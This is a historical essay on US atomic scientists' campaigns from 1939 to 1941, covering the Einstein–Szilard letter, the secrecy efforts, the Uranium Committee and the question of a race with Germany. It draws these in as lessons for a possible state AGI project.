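# The Atomic Scientists' Political Campaigns, from the Einstein–Szilard Letter to Civilian Control, and Their Lessons for a State AGI Project

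## Who the atomic scientists were and how the bomb project was organised

Between 1939 and 1946, physicists and chemists in the United States campaigned to influence US government policy on nuclear weapons. The first campaign urged President Franklin Roosevelt to find out whether an atomic bomb was possible. Later campaigns came from inside the Manhattan Project, the US Army programme, begun in 1942, that built the first atomic bombs. In the summer of 1945, some of its scientists tried and failed to prevent a surprise atomic attack on Japan. After the war, many more of them helped to defeat a bill in Congress that they thought left the Army too much power over atomic energy, and to pass another that gave control of atomic energy to a civilian commission.

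The atomic scientists never formed a single group with a shared programme, and what each of them could attempt depended a good deal on their place in the project. A few could get a meeting with the President, while others could not lawfully tell a friend at another laboratory what they were working on.

### Fission and the fear of a German bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons (uncharged particles found in atomic nuclei) and discovered that the uranium nucleus broke into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner, a physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated that each split released a great deal of energy, and Frisch named the process fission. Each split also releases neutrons, usually two, which can split further nuclei and release more neutrons in a chain reaction. A chain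 reaction can be controlled to produce heat and power, but an uncontrolled one could cause an enormous explosion.

The main difficulty was producing the material. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes a vast industrial effort. In 1941 the chemist Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at Berkeley identified an alternative, plutonium, which forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Chemists can then extract it from the uranium. The Manhattan Project pursued both materials at once, which is much of the reason it grew so large.

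Hahn's results appeared in January 1939, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr announced them at a conference in Washington the same month. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) traced how people reacted over the following year. They found that it was common knowledge that a bomb had come closer, but few scientists thought hard about what it would mean. Most nuclear physicists assumed that if anybody built such a weapon, the next generation would.

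Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in New York, had worried about an atomic bomb for years. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) recounts that he thought of the neutron chain reaction in London in 1933, five years before anyone knew of a process that could drive one, and gave his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. That process, fission, was then discovered in Berlin. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 1999), a US Department of Energy history, Szilard and his fellow Hungarian refugees Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller felt responsible for warning Americans that German scientists might build a bomb first, and that Hitler would be more than willing to use it. They had some grounds for this fear. German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April 1939, the same day that the *New York Times* ran an article about the possibility of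 large fission explosions. German work never got beyond the laboratory, but the Allies had little reliable intelligence on that until late in the war.

American-born physicists were slower to react. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote in the government's official account of the project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (August 1945), that they were so unused to thinking of their science as military that they "hardly realized what needed to be done". The early pressure for government money and for keeping results unpublished came mostly from the small foreign-born group around Szilard.

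### From a committee to an Army command

Authority over the work changed hands three times in under four years. Roosevelt responded to the 1939 letter from Szilard and Albert Einstein by setting up a Uranium Committee, made up of Lyman Briggs, who directed the National Bureau of Standards, and one officer each from the Army and the Navy. Szilard, Wigner and Teller attended its first meeting that October, and the discussion seems to have been based on a memorandum by Szilard. Progress was slow, and the first money, $6,000 for materials, did not arrive until February 1940.

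In June 1940 Roosevelt approved a new civilian body, the National Defense Research Committee, under Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution in Washington. Bush took over the Uranium Committee, removed its military members and, for security, barred foreign-born scientists from membership, including those who had raised the alarm. But a committee member went on consulting Wigner and Teller, and in 1941 Szilard and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi joined technical subcommittees.

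A year later Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development, again under Bush, who now reported directly to the president. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, took over the older committee and became Bush's closest partner on uranium. Uranium was still a minor part of war research. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in all, while the budget for one radar laboratory in Massachusetts was several million dollars.

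That autumn, after British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible, Bush went to see Roosevelt. They agreed to confine discussion of general policy to six men: the President, Vice-President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, Bush and Conant. According to Ord, Bush then told the atomic scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy, but simply to help make the bomb. This ban on political advice is relevant to the later quarrel over military control because it came from a civilian science office and a civilian president, almost a year before the Army took charge.

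The Army joined the project to build the factories. Its Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan District in August 1942, and in September Leslie Groves, an engineer officer whose previous work included building the Pentagon, took command. Groves carried out policies set by a Military Policy Committee. Bush chaired the committee, with Conant as his alternate, and one general and one admiral also sat on it. In May 1943 the Army took over the research contracts as well, and its control was then complete, according to Smyth.

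At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, and by the end of the war Groves had spent roughly $2.2 billion. Research scientists had dominated the early effort, but in the larger project they "played a supporting role", as Gosling puts it. Groves seems to have seen them that way too. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, writes that he thought their contribution crucial, but only one of many critical components.

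### Four sites, one of them with time to think

The Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) at the University of Chicago came first. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of chain-reaction research, decided in January 1942 to gather the work there. On 2 December, Fermi's team, working in a racket court under the stands of the university's sports field, ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Their reactor used 400 tons of graphite and 56 tons of uranium metal and oxide, and produced half a watt. Chicago's physicists then designed the reactors that would make plutonium, and its chemists worked out how to extract it.

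Two other sites produced the fissile material for the bombs. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated uranium-235 by several methods that fed into one another, and also ran a pilot reactor. Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington state, made plutonium in three full-scale reactors. Both sent this material to Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory on a mesa in New Mexico, where the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and his staff designed and built the bombs.

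The Met Lab's role in the project began to shrink around the time Fermi's reactor succeeded. On 1 December 1942, the day before the reactor ran, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plants. The Chicago scientists had wanted that job, and they complained to Compton that their laboratory was becoming a subsidiary of DuPont. In February 1943 DuPont adopted their water-cooled reactor in place of its own design. But once construction was under way, Gosling writes, Met Lab research became "increasingly unimportant" to the race for the bomb, and its scientists served mainly as consultants. In late 1944 Conant sent everyone he could spare from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos.

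The political scientist John Mark Hansen points out in The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* that the people left at Chicago had time to try to shape how the government used their work. The staff at Los Alamos, by contrast, had a test to prepare for July 1945 and a uranium bomb to deliver by 1 August. Spare time probably doesn't fully explain the Chicago scientists' political activity. Chicago also had several émigrés with strong views about science and the state, and a standing grievance about who ran the project.

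### Compartmentalisation

Groves compartmentalised the project, so that staff learned only what their own task required. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Many found out what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

Scientists had asked for secrecy first. In the spring of 1939 Szilard's circle tried to persuade physicists in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on fission. The leading French physicist, Frédéric Joliot, refused, and papers kept appearing for about another year, until American scientists set up a committee to vet them. This voluntary vetting was meant to keep results from Germany. The Army's rule was compulsory and also kept them from colleagues. Los Alamos got a partial exemption because Oppenheimer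 insisted that its scientists needed to talk to one another at weekly colloquia to solve their problems. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, describes an Oppenheimer memorandum on the subject as an attempt at a middle ground between the open exchange most scientists preferred and what Groves wanted.

The rule closed off nearly every normal route for anyone with a political point to make. A Chicago physicist who feared an arms race could not freely discuss it with one at Los Alamos, write to a newspaper or go to Congress, where few members knew that the project existed. The remaining options were to send a memorandum up the chain of command or privately approach somebody powerful. The scientists also lacked facts they needed for their arguments. By July 1945, for instance, American officials were reading intercepted Japanese messages about a possible surrender, but the people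 at Chicago debating whether to warn Japan had no access to them. For Groves, by contrast, Gosling observes that secrecy made it possible to take decisions with "little regard for normal peacetime political considerations".

The system was worse at stopping leaks. Security officers opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed designs for the plutonium bomb.

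Ord thinks that shutting the scientists out of policy was "a large mistake", since they had done much of the best thinking about it. He thinks officials should have commissioned their advice, with no obligation to follow it. This is easier to say after the Cold War, but one part of the argument doesn't depend on hindsight. All six men whom Roosevelt allowed to discuss policy had other demanding wartime jobs and gave the subject little attention.

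### Refugees, administrators and working scientists

Three groups recur in the campaigns, and access to power separates them better than opinion does.

The refugees who started the effort had scientific reputations but no official positions, and Szilard was the central figure among them. At Chicago in 1942 he was in charge of acquiring materials and was already complaining noisily about the pace of decisions. Wigner was there too, as were James Franck, a German physicist, and Eugene Rabinowitch, a Russian-born biophysicist. Franck had seen at first hand what a state could do with science as an officer in the German unit that brought chlorine gas to the battlefield in the First World War, and he came to regret it deeply. Fermi is harder to place. Smyth counts him in Szilard's circle, but he resisted Szilard's demands for secrecy in 1939, and by 1945 he was a scientific adviser to the Interim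 Committee, which Stimson set up that May to advise on the bomb and on postwar atomic policy.

Bush, Conant, Compton, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, were scientist-administrators. They routinely dealt with Groves and the War Department, and Bush could go to the President. Several of them worried about an arms race as much as Szilard did, but they raised their concerns privately with officials they already worked with. They were also responsible for delivering a bomb.

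The younger working scientists were far more numerous but had almost no voice until August 1945. One of them was John Simpson, a young American physicist at the Met Lab who, according to The Atlantic essay, grew up amid the social reforms of the New Deal. Few of these younger scientists had any experience of Washington. Once the bombings had made the project public, they could organise, lecture and lobby, and the postwar campaigns depended heavily on them. The boundaries between the groups were loose. Seaborg, still in his early thirties, served with Szilard on the committee that produced the Franck Report, the June 1945 memorandum against a surprise atomic attack on Japan.

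### Timeline, 1939–1947

Most of these dates come from Gosling and Smyth; Ord supplies the date of the petition.

- **January 1939:** Hahn and Strassmann publish the discovery of fission.
- **2 August 1939:** Einstein writes to Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb.
- **1 September 1939:** Germany invades Poland.
- **21 October 1939:** The Uranium Committee meets for the first time.
- **June 1940:** Bush's National Defense Research Committee takes over uranium research.
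- **28 June 1941:** Roosevelt creates the Office of Scientific Research and Development.
- **9 October 1941:** Bush briefs Roosevelt on the British findings.
- **7 December 1941:** Japan attacks Pearl Harbor.
- **January 1942:** Compton decides to concentrate chain-reaction work at Chicago.
- **13 August 1942:** The Army establishes the Manhattan District.
- **17 September 1942:** Groves takes command.
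- **2 December 1942:** Fermi's team achieves a chain reaction at Chicago.
- **March 1943:** Scientists begin to arrive at Los Alamos.
- **1 May 1943:** The Army takes over the research contracts.
- **September 1944:** Roosevelt and Churchill reject Bohr's proposal for openness about atomic energy.
- **12 April 1945:** Roosevelt dies and Harry Truman becomes President.
- **7 May 1945:** Germany surrenders.
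- **31 May and 1 June 1945:** The Interim Committee discusses the use of the bomb.
- **June 1945:** Seven Met Lab scientists submit the Franck Report.
- **16 July 1945:** Los Alamos tests a plutonium bomb in New Mexico.
- **17 July 1945:** Szilard and 69 co-signers address a petition to Truman.
- **6 and 9 August 1945:** American aircraft drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- **14 August 1945:** Japan surrenders.
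- **3 October 1945:** Truman urges Congress to pass the May–Johnson bill, which many project scientists oppose.
- **Late 1945:** Project scientists form the Federation of Atomic Scientists (FAS), soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists.
- **20 December 1945:** Senator Brien McMahon introduces a rival bill.
- **14 June 1946:** The United States presents a plan for international control at the United Nations.
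- **1 August 1946:** Truman signs the McMahon Act.
- **1 January 1947:** The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) takes over from the Army.

In a state AGI project, a government would own, direct or control the building of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people). People debating such a project look to the atomic scientists because theirs is an unusually well-documented case of scientists who foresaw what a technology might do, took it to their government and then tried to influence its use. Ord treats the bomb as a reference case for AI but warns that the two differ in important ways. States built the bomb as a weapon during a total war, whereas AI is not in itself a weapon and companies may do much of the work of building it.

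## The Einstein–Szilard letter and the effort to get the government to act, 1939–1941

Before Szilard asked the government for anything, he tried to get other physicists to keep quiet. He had already kept his own idea for a nuclear chain reaction secret for five years. In 1932 he read *The World Set Free*, an H. G. Wells novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. In *Reminiscences*, a memoir taped some twenty years after the events, Szilard (1968) recalled that because of Wells he knew what a chain reaction would mean when he applied to patent one in 1934. In Britain an inventor could keep a patent secret only by assigning it to the government, so he assigned his to the Admiralty. He then spent years looking for an element that would sustain the reaction, but gave up and wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent. Hahn and Strassmann were discovering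 fission in Berlin that month. Szilard heard about it from Wigner in January and telegraphed London to cancel his letter.

### The attempt to withhold results

Szilard saw at once that a splitting uranium nucleus ought to release neutrons. If it did, he wanted physicists in the United States, Britain and France to discuss the matter privately and publish nothing. He started with Fermi, who had recently arrived at Columbia University in New York. Fermi's reply was "Nuts!", and Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi went to ask him why. Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming that a chain reaction would happen and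 taking precautions.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot in Paris to propose the ban. A month later he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons at Columbia, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with $2,000 borrowed from an inventor friend. Fermi's group also detected them. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* to establish priority and asked the editor to hold them. According to Badash and colleagues, Szilard and his allies had by then won over Bohr, two leading British physicists, a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington and the journal's editor.

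Joliot's team published anyway, on 18 March. Fermi now saw no point in withholding the Columbia results. Szilard wanted to keep them secret, arguing that Joliot would eventually have to agree to secrecy, since the Americans would know his results and he would not know theirs. George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, decided to publish, partly because Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results. That physicist had learned them from Szilard and had promised to keep them secret.

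The events that followed support Szilard's view of the danger. On 22 April Joliot's team published a second paper, estimating that each fission released 3.5 neutrons. Two days later the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of an explosive. A physicist at Göttingen alerted the education ministry, which convened the secret meeting of 29 April. In Britain, a minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office on 26 April to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could. Badash and colleagues trace these German and British actions to the French paper.

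Silence might not have lasted. Ord notes that once Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer knew about fission, each thought of the chain reaction independently, within about a week of one another. A successful ban might have gained some months, but probably not years.

The voluntary censorship of 1940 worked better. That spring Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, which determined whether it could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but Pegram sided with Szilard. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, not to publish the idea that a reactor would produce a new element usable in bombs. But in June 1940 two Berkeley scientists published their discovery of element 93, which decays into plutonium, and German scientists read the paper.

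Withholding Fermi's graphite measurement may have mattered most. German physicists measured their own graphite, found that it absorbed too many neutrons and chose heavy water instead, which only one plant, in Norway, then produced in quantity. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* that the German measurement, which historians have often treated as a blunder, was correct, because German graphite contained more impurities than American graphite. If so, publishing Fermi's result might have shown the Germans that purer graphite would work. Nobody can know what they would have done with it, but this is probably the strongest argument that the secrecy campaign slowed Germany down. The campaign also alerted Soviet physicists, which Szilard doesn't seem to have foreseen. In 1940 they noticed that well-known American names were disappearing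 from the journals, and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb.

### From a letter to Belgium to a letter to Roosevelt

The physicists first approached the government through the Navy. In March 1939 Fermi, with his usual caution, described the work to naval and army officers and government scientists in Washington. The Navy was more interested in powering submarines than in explosives. It offered $1,500 to the Carnegie Institution, which turned down the money but agreed to do the research. In July Szilard asked a Navy adviser for funds and learned that regulations made such funding nearly impossible.

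By then Szilard had calculated that a reactor made of uranium and graphite looked promising, and he and Wigner had begun to worry about the large uranium deposits in the Belgian Congo. They wanted to warn Belgium against selling the ore to Germany. Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so in July they drove out to see him at his holiday cabin on Long Island. Einstein had not heard about the possibility of a chain reaction, but he grasped the implications quickly. He preferred to write to a Belgian cabinet minister he knew rather than the queen, and Wigner insisted on first giving the State Department two weeks to object. Einstein dictated a draft in German.

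Szilard was uneasy about this plan and looked for someone who better understood how things worked in America. A fellow refugee sent him to Alexander Sachs, an economist at the Lehman Corporation who had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal. Sachs told him that the government departments were no use and that the matter should go to the White House. He said he would personally deliver a letter from Einstein to the President if Einstein wrote one.

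Szilard went back to Long Island with Teller, then sent Einstein a long and a short version of the letter because he did not know how much a president would read. Einstein signed the longer one, dated 2 August 1939. His biographer Walter Isaacson, in a passage quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*, writes that Einstein was deeply involved in writing and revising the letter and in deciding how to get it to the President. Isaacson's account contradicts the common claim that Einstein only lent his name.

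Szilard gave the letter to Sachs in mid-August with a technical memorandum, but Sachs did not get to see Roosevelt for almost two months. War broke out in Europe, and Roosevelt had little time for anything else. Sachs may also have contributed to the delay. According to the UW iSchool, he had a reputation as a talker, and the President's staff kept their distance from him. The three Hungarians had decided to give him two more weeks before trying another route, but he got his appointment on 11 October.

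Accounts differ on whether Sachs read the letter aloud. *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) says he presented his own summary, starting with nuclear power and medicine and finishing with bombs. Roosevelt replied that "what you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up", and told his aide that this required action. Roosevelt wrote to Einstein on 19 October 1939 that he had convened a board, the Uranium Committee, to "thoroughly investigate the possibilities" of the suggestion about uranium (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939).

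### What Einstein asked for

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Einstein-Szilard Letter* reproduces the full letter, which is less than two typed pages long. Einstein told Roosevelt that scientists could almost certainly achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium in the immediate future. He called it "conceivable—though much less certain" that they could also make extremely powerful bombs. He imagined a ship carrying such a bomb into a port, and thought it might well be too heavy for an aircraft.

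He then suggested that Roosevelt choose somebody he trusted, perhaps in an unofficial capacity, to keep the administration in permanent contact with the physicists. This person would have two jobs:

- to keep government departments informed and recommend action, above all to secure a supply of uranium ore for the United States;
- to speed up the experiments, by finding private donors if the work needed money and by getting help from industrial laboratories that had the right equipment.

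Einstein asked Roosevelt for a liaison officer and some donors, not for a bomb, a government laboratory or federal money. Szilard later confirmed that the group wanted only "the blessing of the government", which they would then take to charitable foundations. Badash and colleagues read the letter the same way, and add that it avoids any moral question about such a weapon. Popular accounts tend to exaggerate the request. According to Time, Einstein urged the country to "begin work on its own atomic weapons". Stoff (2011), in *The "Einstein Letter"*, calls the letter a master plan for the Manhattan Project, which is hard to reconcile with such a limited request. Nobody at the White House missed the military point, though, since Sachs made his case to ordnance experts as well as to the President.

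The letter ends with the little evidence it has about Germany. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior official in the German foreign ministry, belonged to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating some of the American work.

### The Uranium Committee's first two years

Money came up almost by accident at the Uranium Committee's first meeting, on 21 October. Teller reported that an absent physicist advised against spending more than $15,000 on this research. Colonel Adamson, who represented the Army, then asked how much the scientists needed. Szilard said about $2,000 for graphite, and perhaps $6,000 in all, including any experiments that followed. Adamson replied at length that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that what won wars was the morale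 of the troops. Wigner interrupted to say that in that case perhaps the Army's budget could be cut, and Adamson told him he could have his $2,000.

The $6,000 was a considerable sum for physicists at the time. Earlier that week Szilard had asked Union Carbide and Carbon to lend him $2,000 worth of graphite, and a director had replied that he couldn't gamble with the stockholders' money. The company later offered to sell him some.

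Szilard called it incredible that, between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940, nobody in the United States ran any experiments aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium. Fermi had turned to cosmic rays while he waited for the graphite. Szilard heard nothing from Washington and passed the time with calculations.

In early 1940 Szilard read a new paper by Joliot and became convinced that a reactor of uranium and graphite would work. He wrote this up for the *Physical Review* and went to see Einstein again. They agreed that Szilard would pressure the government by threatening to publish unless officials asked him not to and were willing to act. This was a reversal for Szilard, who had pleaded for secrecy for a year. The threat was at least partly a bluff, because he had asked the editor to delay the paper.

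Einstein wrote a second letter, dated 7 March 1940, and sent it to Sachs to pass on. *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (Elert, 1997) reprints it. Einstein reported that German uranium research had intensified since the outbreak of war, was now highly secret, and had spread to a second Berlin institute, a physics institute that the government had taken over. He also mentioned that Szilard's work would be published unless somebody delayed it.

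Roosevelt responded by asking the committee to meet again. Its chairman, Briggs, at first planned to exclude Szilard and Fermi because the subject was secret, even though the secret research was largely their own. Sachs objected furiously, and both men attended the meeting on 27 April.

Two days before the meeting, Einstein wrote a third letter, supporting Sachs's idea for a different kind of organisation. The government committee would suggest trustees for a nonprofit body, which, with the committee's approval, would raise money from public or private sources and run the large experiments. Einstein thought this would be much faster than "a loose cooperation of university laboratories and government departments". Like the original letter, the plan had the government approve the work without owning it. But Roosevelt put the uranium work under Bush's new defence research committee that June,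 and Badash and colleagues write that private and industrial funding was no longer an issue once military money had arrived.

The same month, Briggs convened a technical group that included Szilard, Fermi and Wigner, and began by telling them that he would dissolve the group at the end of the meeting. As Szilard remembered it, they were discussing sums of around half a million dollars, and if the work failed, Congress might investigate. It would then be awkward if the advice had come from people who were not long-standing American citizens. Bush had a different reason, security, for excluding foreign-born scientists from the main committee, but the result for the refugees was much the same. Wigner wrote a polite letter offering to work for the government on anything to do with defence except uranium.

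Szilard said the episode delayed the work by six months. In November 1940 he joined Columbia's payroll at $4,000 a year, under a $40,000 government contract to develop the reactor that he and Fermi had designed. He said that they had previously suffered from a lack of official recognition, but now "we were suffering from having official recognition". The chemist Harold Urey, who was studying how to separate uranium-235, had orders not to discuss with Szilard and Fermi whether it could be produced in quantity. The experts on chain reactions and the experts on separation therefore could not combine their knowledge, and none of them could tell the government that a uranium-235 bomb was feasible.

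### Did the letter cause the Manhattan Project?

Many institutions say the letter led to the Manhattan Project, including the Library of Congress in *Einstein's Fateful Letter*. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History sees "no doubt" that the letter was vital. Stoff writes, a little more carefully, that it persuaded Roosevelt to take the first steps toward the project. This is accurate as a sequence of events, since Bush and then the Army inherited the Uranium Committee's work.

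Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the Einstein–Szilard letter mattered much. Roosevelt had heard about fission before the letter reached him, and something like the Uranium Committee might have started anyway. More importantly, the committee was not heading towards a bomb. By early 1941 it had concluded that atomic bombs were feasible in theory but that nobody was likely to build one soon. If the effort had gone no further, Wellerstein thinks, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945.

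The change came from Britain, where in March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham, wrote a secret memorandum for the government. Scientists had assumed that a bomb would need tons of uranium and would rely on slow neutrons, which uranium-235 absorbs more readily. Such a bomb would fizzle, because the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had split. Frisch and Peierls apparently needed only a few days to work out that fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 would act quickly enough, and that a few kilograms would be sufficient. Their figure was too low, but the essential physics was right.

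The British government's MAUD Committee reported in July 1941 that an atomic bomb was practicable. American scientists were well behind. In May 1941, a review led by Arthur Compton was still describing a bomb based on slow neutrons. The British sent their report to Briggs, who filed it away without showing it to his scientists. When no answer came, Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why. According to Ord, Oliphant went directly to Lawrence at Berkeley, and the two argued for a much larger effort.

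Bush, Lawrence, Compton and others then took over the work from the Uranium Committee. Roosevelt approved the larger effort on 9 October 1941, but the programme didn't move from research to production until mid-1942. By Ord's figures, the US spent about $15 million on the bomb between the letter's delivery and September 1942, and about $1.8 billion over the next three years.

The main reason to doubt that Einstein's letter was decisive is that Frisch and Peierls worked independently of it, so the British findings would have reached Washington anyway. Badash and colleagues also think that other causes would probably have produced a bomb project without the letter. The Department of Energy describes Roosevelt's approval of uranium research in October 1939 as "merely the first decision among many".

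The best argument for the letter is that it started the reactor work sooner. The first $6,000 paid for the graphite that Fermi measured, and the work at Columbia led to the Chicago reactor and then to plutonium. The first bombs were ready only in the last weeks of the war, so if the reactor work had started even a few months later, there might have been no plutonium bomb before Japan surrendered. But the committee that the letter created also wasted time by leaving the physicists idle for most of a year, keeping Urey's work apart from Szilard's and shelving the MAUD report. It is hard to say whether the letter saved more time than the committee lost. On the whole, Wellerstein's case is stronger. Einstein's letter got the physicists a hearing and a little money, but only the British calculations, two years later, persuaded the people who could spend billions.

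The government helped make the letter famous. In 1945 officials inserted loose copies of it into many early copies of the Smyth Report. Wellerstein thinks they did this partly to justify themselves, since it was difficult for anyone else to object if the world's most famous scientist, a known pacifist, had thought the bomb necessary.

### Was there a race with Germany?

Szilard's group had little evidence of a German programme, but their suspicion was largely correct in 1939. The officials who met in Berlin on 29 April decided to collect all the uranium in Germany, and the man in charge, Abraham Esau, banned the export of uranium compounds. This was probably the halt in sales that Einstein mentioned. Badash and colleagues write that by the time war broke out, Germany was the only major power with a military office devoted entirely to the military uses of fission.

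Germany's uranium project never became a serious effort to build a bomb. In early 1942, as the war turned against Germany, the Army Ordnance Office decided to concentrate on weapons it could use soon. It gave up the project, which a civilian research council continued. In June Albert Speer, the munitions minister, became convinced that an atomic bomb was futile. According to Belfield's *Are you really in a race?*, Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany was short of the materials and workers needed. Speer instead backed the V-2 rocket, which cost about 2 billion marks, compared with about 10 million for the whole wartime nuclear programme.

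Historians still disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Mark Walker, the leading specialist, says it depends on what one means by trying. The Nazi state never made the industrial effort that a bomb required, but in Walker's view the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues reject that view of the scientists. They point out that nobody in Germany produced anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum or worked on uranium-235 with fast neutrons, and they conclude that a German bomb programme did not fail, because it "was never started".

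Both sides agree that Germany had no industrial project, so their dispute makes little difference to whether the Allies were really racing anyone after 1942. Popp and colleagues also think that Germany never had the means to build a uranium bomb, but that an all-out plutonium programme begun by about mid-1940 might just possibly have produced a few bombs in 1944. A German bomb was therefore unlikely but possible when Einstein signed the letter in 1939.

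American fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as Germany was scaling back its effort to build one. In June Compton warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no intelligence to support this and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own and had started earlier. Wellerstein believes the fear was genuine, but it was also convenient for Compton, who wanted the American project to move faster.

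The Allies learned gradually that Germany was making little progress towards a bomb. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that the British had good signs of this by the summer of 1942, when an informant at the Norwegian plant told them that its heavy water was going to only two addresses in Germany, at least one of them purely academic. This was consistent with small-scale research but could not rule out a bomb project elsewhere. By the end of 1943, British intelligence also had a spy in German scientific publishing, saw no sign of large factories, and could track the physicist Werner Heisenberg much more easily than would be likely if he were running a secret weapons programme. The British concluded that the German work was not getting anywhere and told the Americans.

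In January 1944 Groves agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but wrote that the Allies could not accept this as final while definite possibilities of error remained. Since it is nearly impossible to prove that a secret project doesn't exist, almost no evidence could have met this standard before Germany fell. Other officials were quietly changing their minds. Stimson told members of Congress in February 1944 that the country was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race to them in the past tense.

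Samuel Goudsmit was the scientific head of Alsos, a US mission that followed the armies into Europe to investigate German nuclear research. In November 1944 he concluded from captured papers and laboratories, and from interviews, that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves seems to have accepted this fully only in the spring of 1945. According to Time, Goudsmit later told a Senate hearing that top German physicists had thought such weapons "a hundred years away".

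Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies did so little spying on the German bomb project before D-Day, when fear of that project was a key reason for having their own. Part of the explanation may be that nobody running the Manhattan Project had much to gain from finding out how far Germany had got. They were already hurrying, so evidence of German progress would have changed little, while evidence that Germany was behind would have weakened the case for hurrying.

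Meanwhile, the project's aim changed. As early as June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that its emphasis would shift if they had in mind using the bomb against Japan rather than Germany. By the end of 1944 even scientists at Los Alamos seem to have realised that Germany would not be the target, but only one of them, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, left. Wellerstein argues that this shift explains much of the apparent change of heart in Szilard, who had pressed for the bomb in 1939 and opposed its use in 1945. He had wanted a deterrent against Hitler, but by 1945 the government had a weapon to use against a country with no bomb of its own. Belfield takes the episode as a warning to people who may come to believe they are in a race to build AGI.

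### Einstein's exclusion and regret

Einstein never worked on the bomb. He declined to attend the Uranium Committee's first meeting, and in 1940 the government denied him a security clearance. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History attributes the denial to his pacifism. In late 1941 Bush considered asking for his help with a method of separating uranium-235, but decided not to press for it. According to Wellerstein, officials thought Einstein politically unreliable, the FBI had a thick file on him, and his style of physics did not suit practical problems. The FBI's reasons remain unclear. The History Reader's *Albert Einstein and the Atomic Bomb* reports that the letter explaining them is the only document missing from his file. It also argues that neither his alleged communist sympathies nor antisemitism at the FBI is likely to be the full explanation, since the project employed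 people with much closer communist ties and depended on Jewish refugees.

In March 1945, Einstein signed a fourth letter to Roosevelt, introducing Szilard, who by then wanted to discuss policy for the finished bomb. Because Einstein had been excluded from the project, he had to write that secrecy prevented him from knowing what Szilard would propose. Roosevelt died before he saw the letter.

Einstein later called the 1939 letter the greatest mistake of his life. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he also said that he would never have lifted a finger if he had known that the Germans would not succeed in building a bomb. But he thought he had reason to act, and the JC's *On this day* notes that he pointed to the danger that the Germans would build such weapons.

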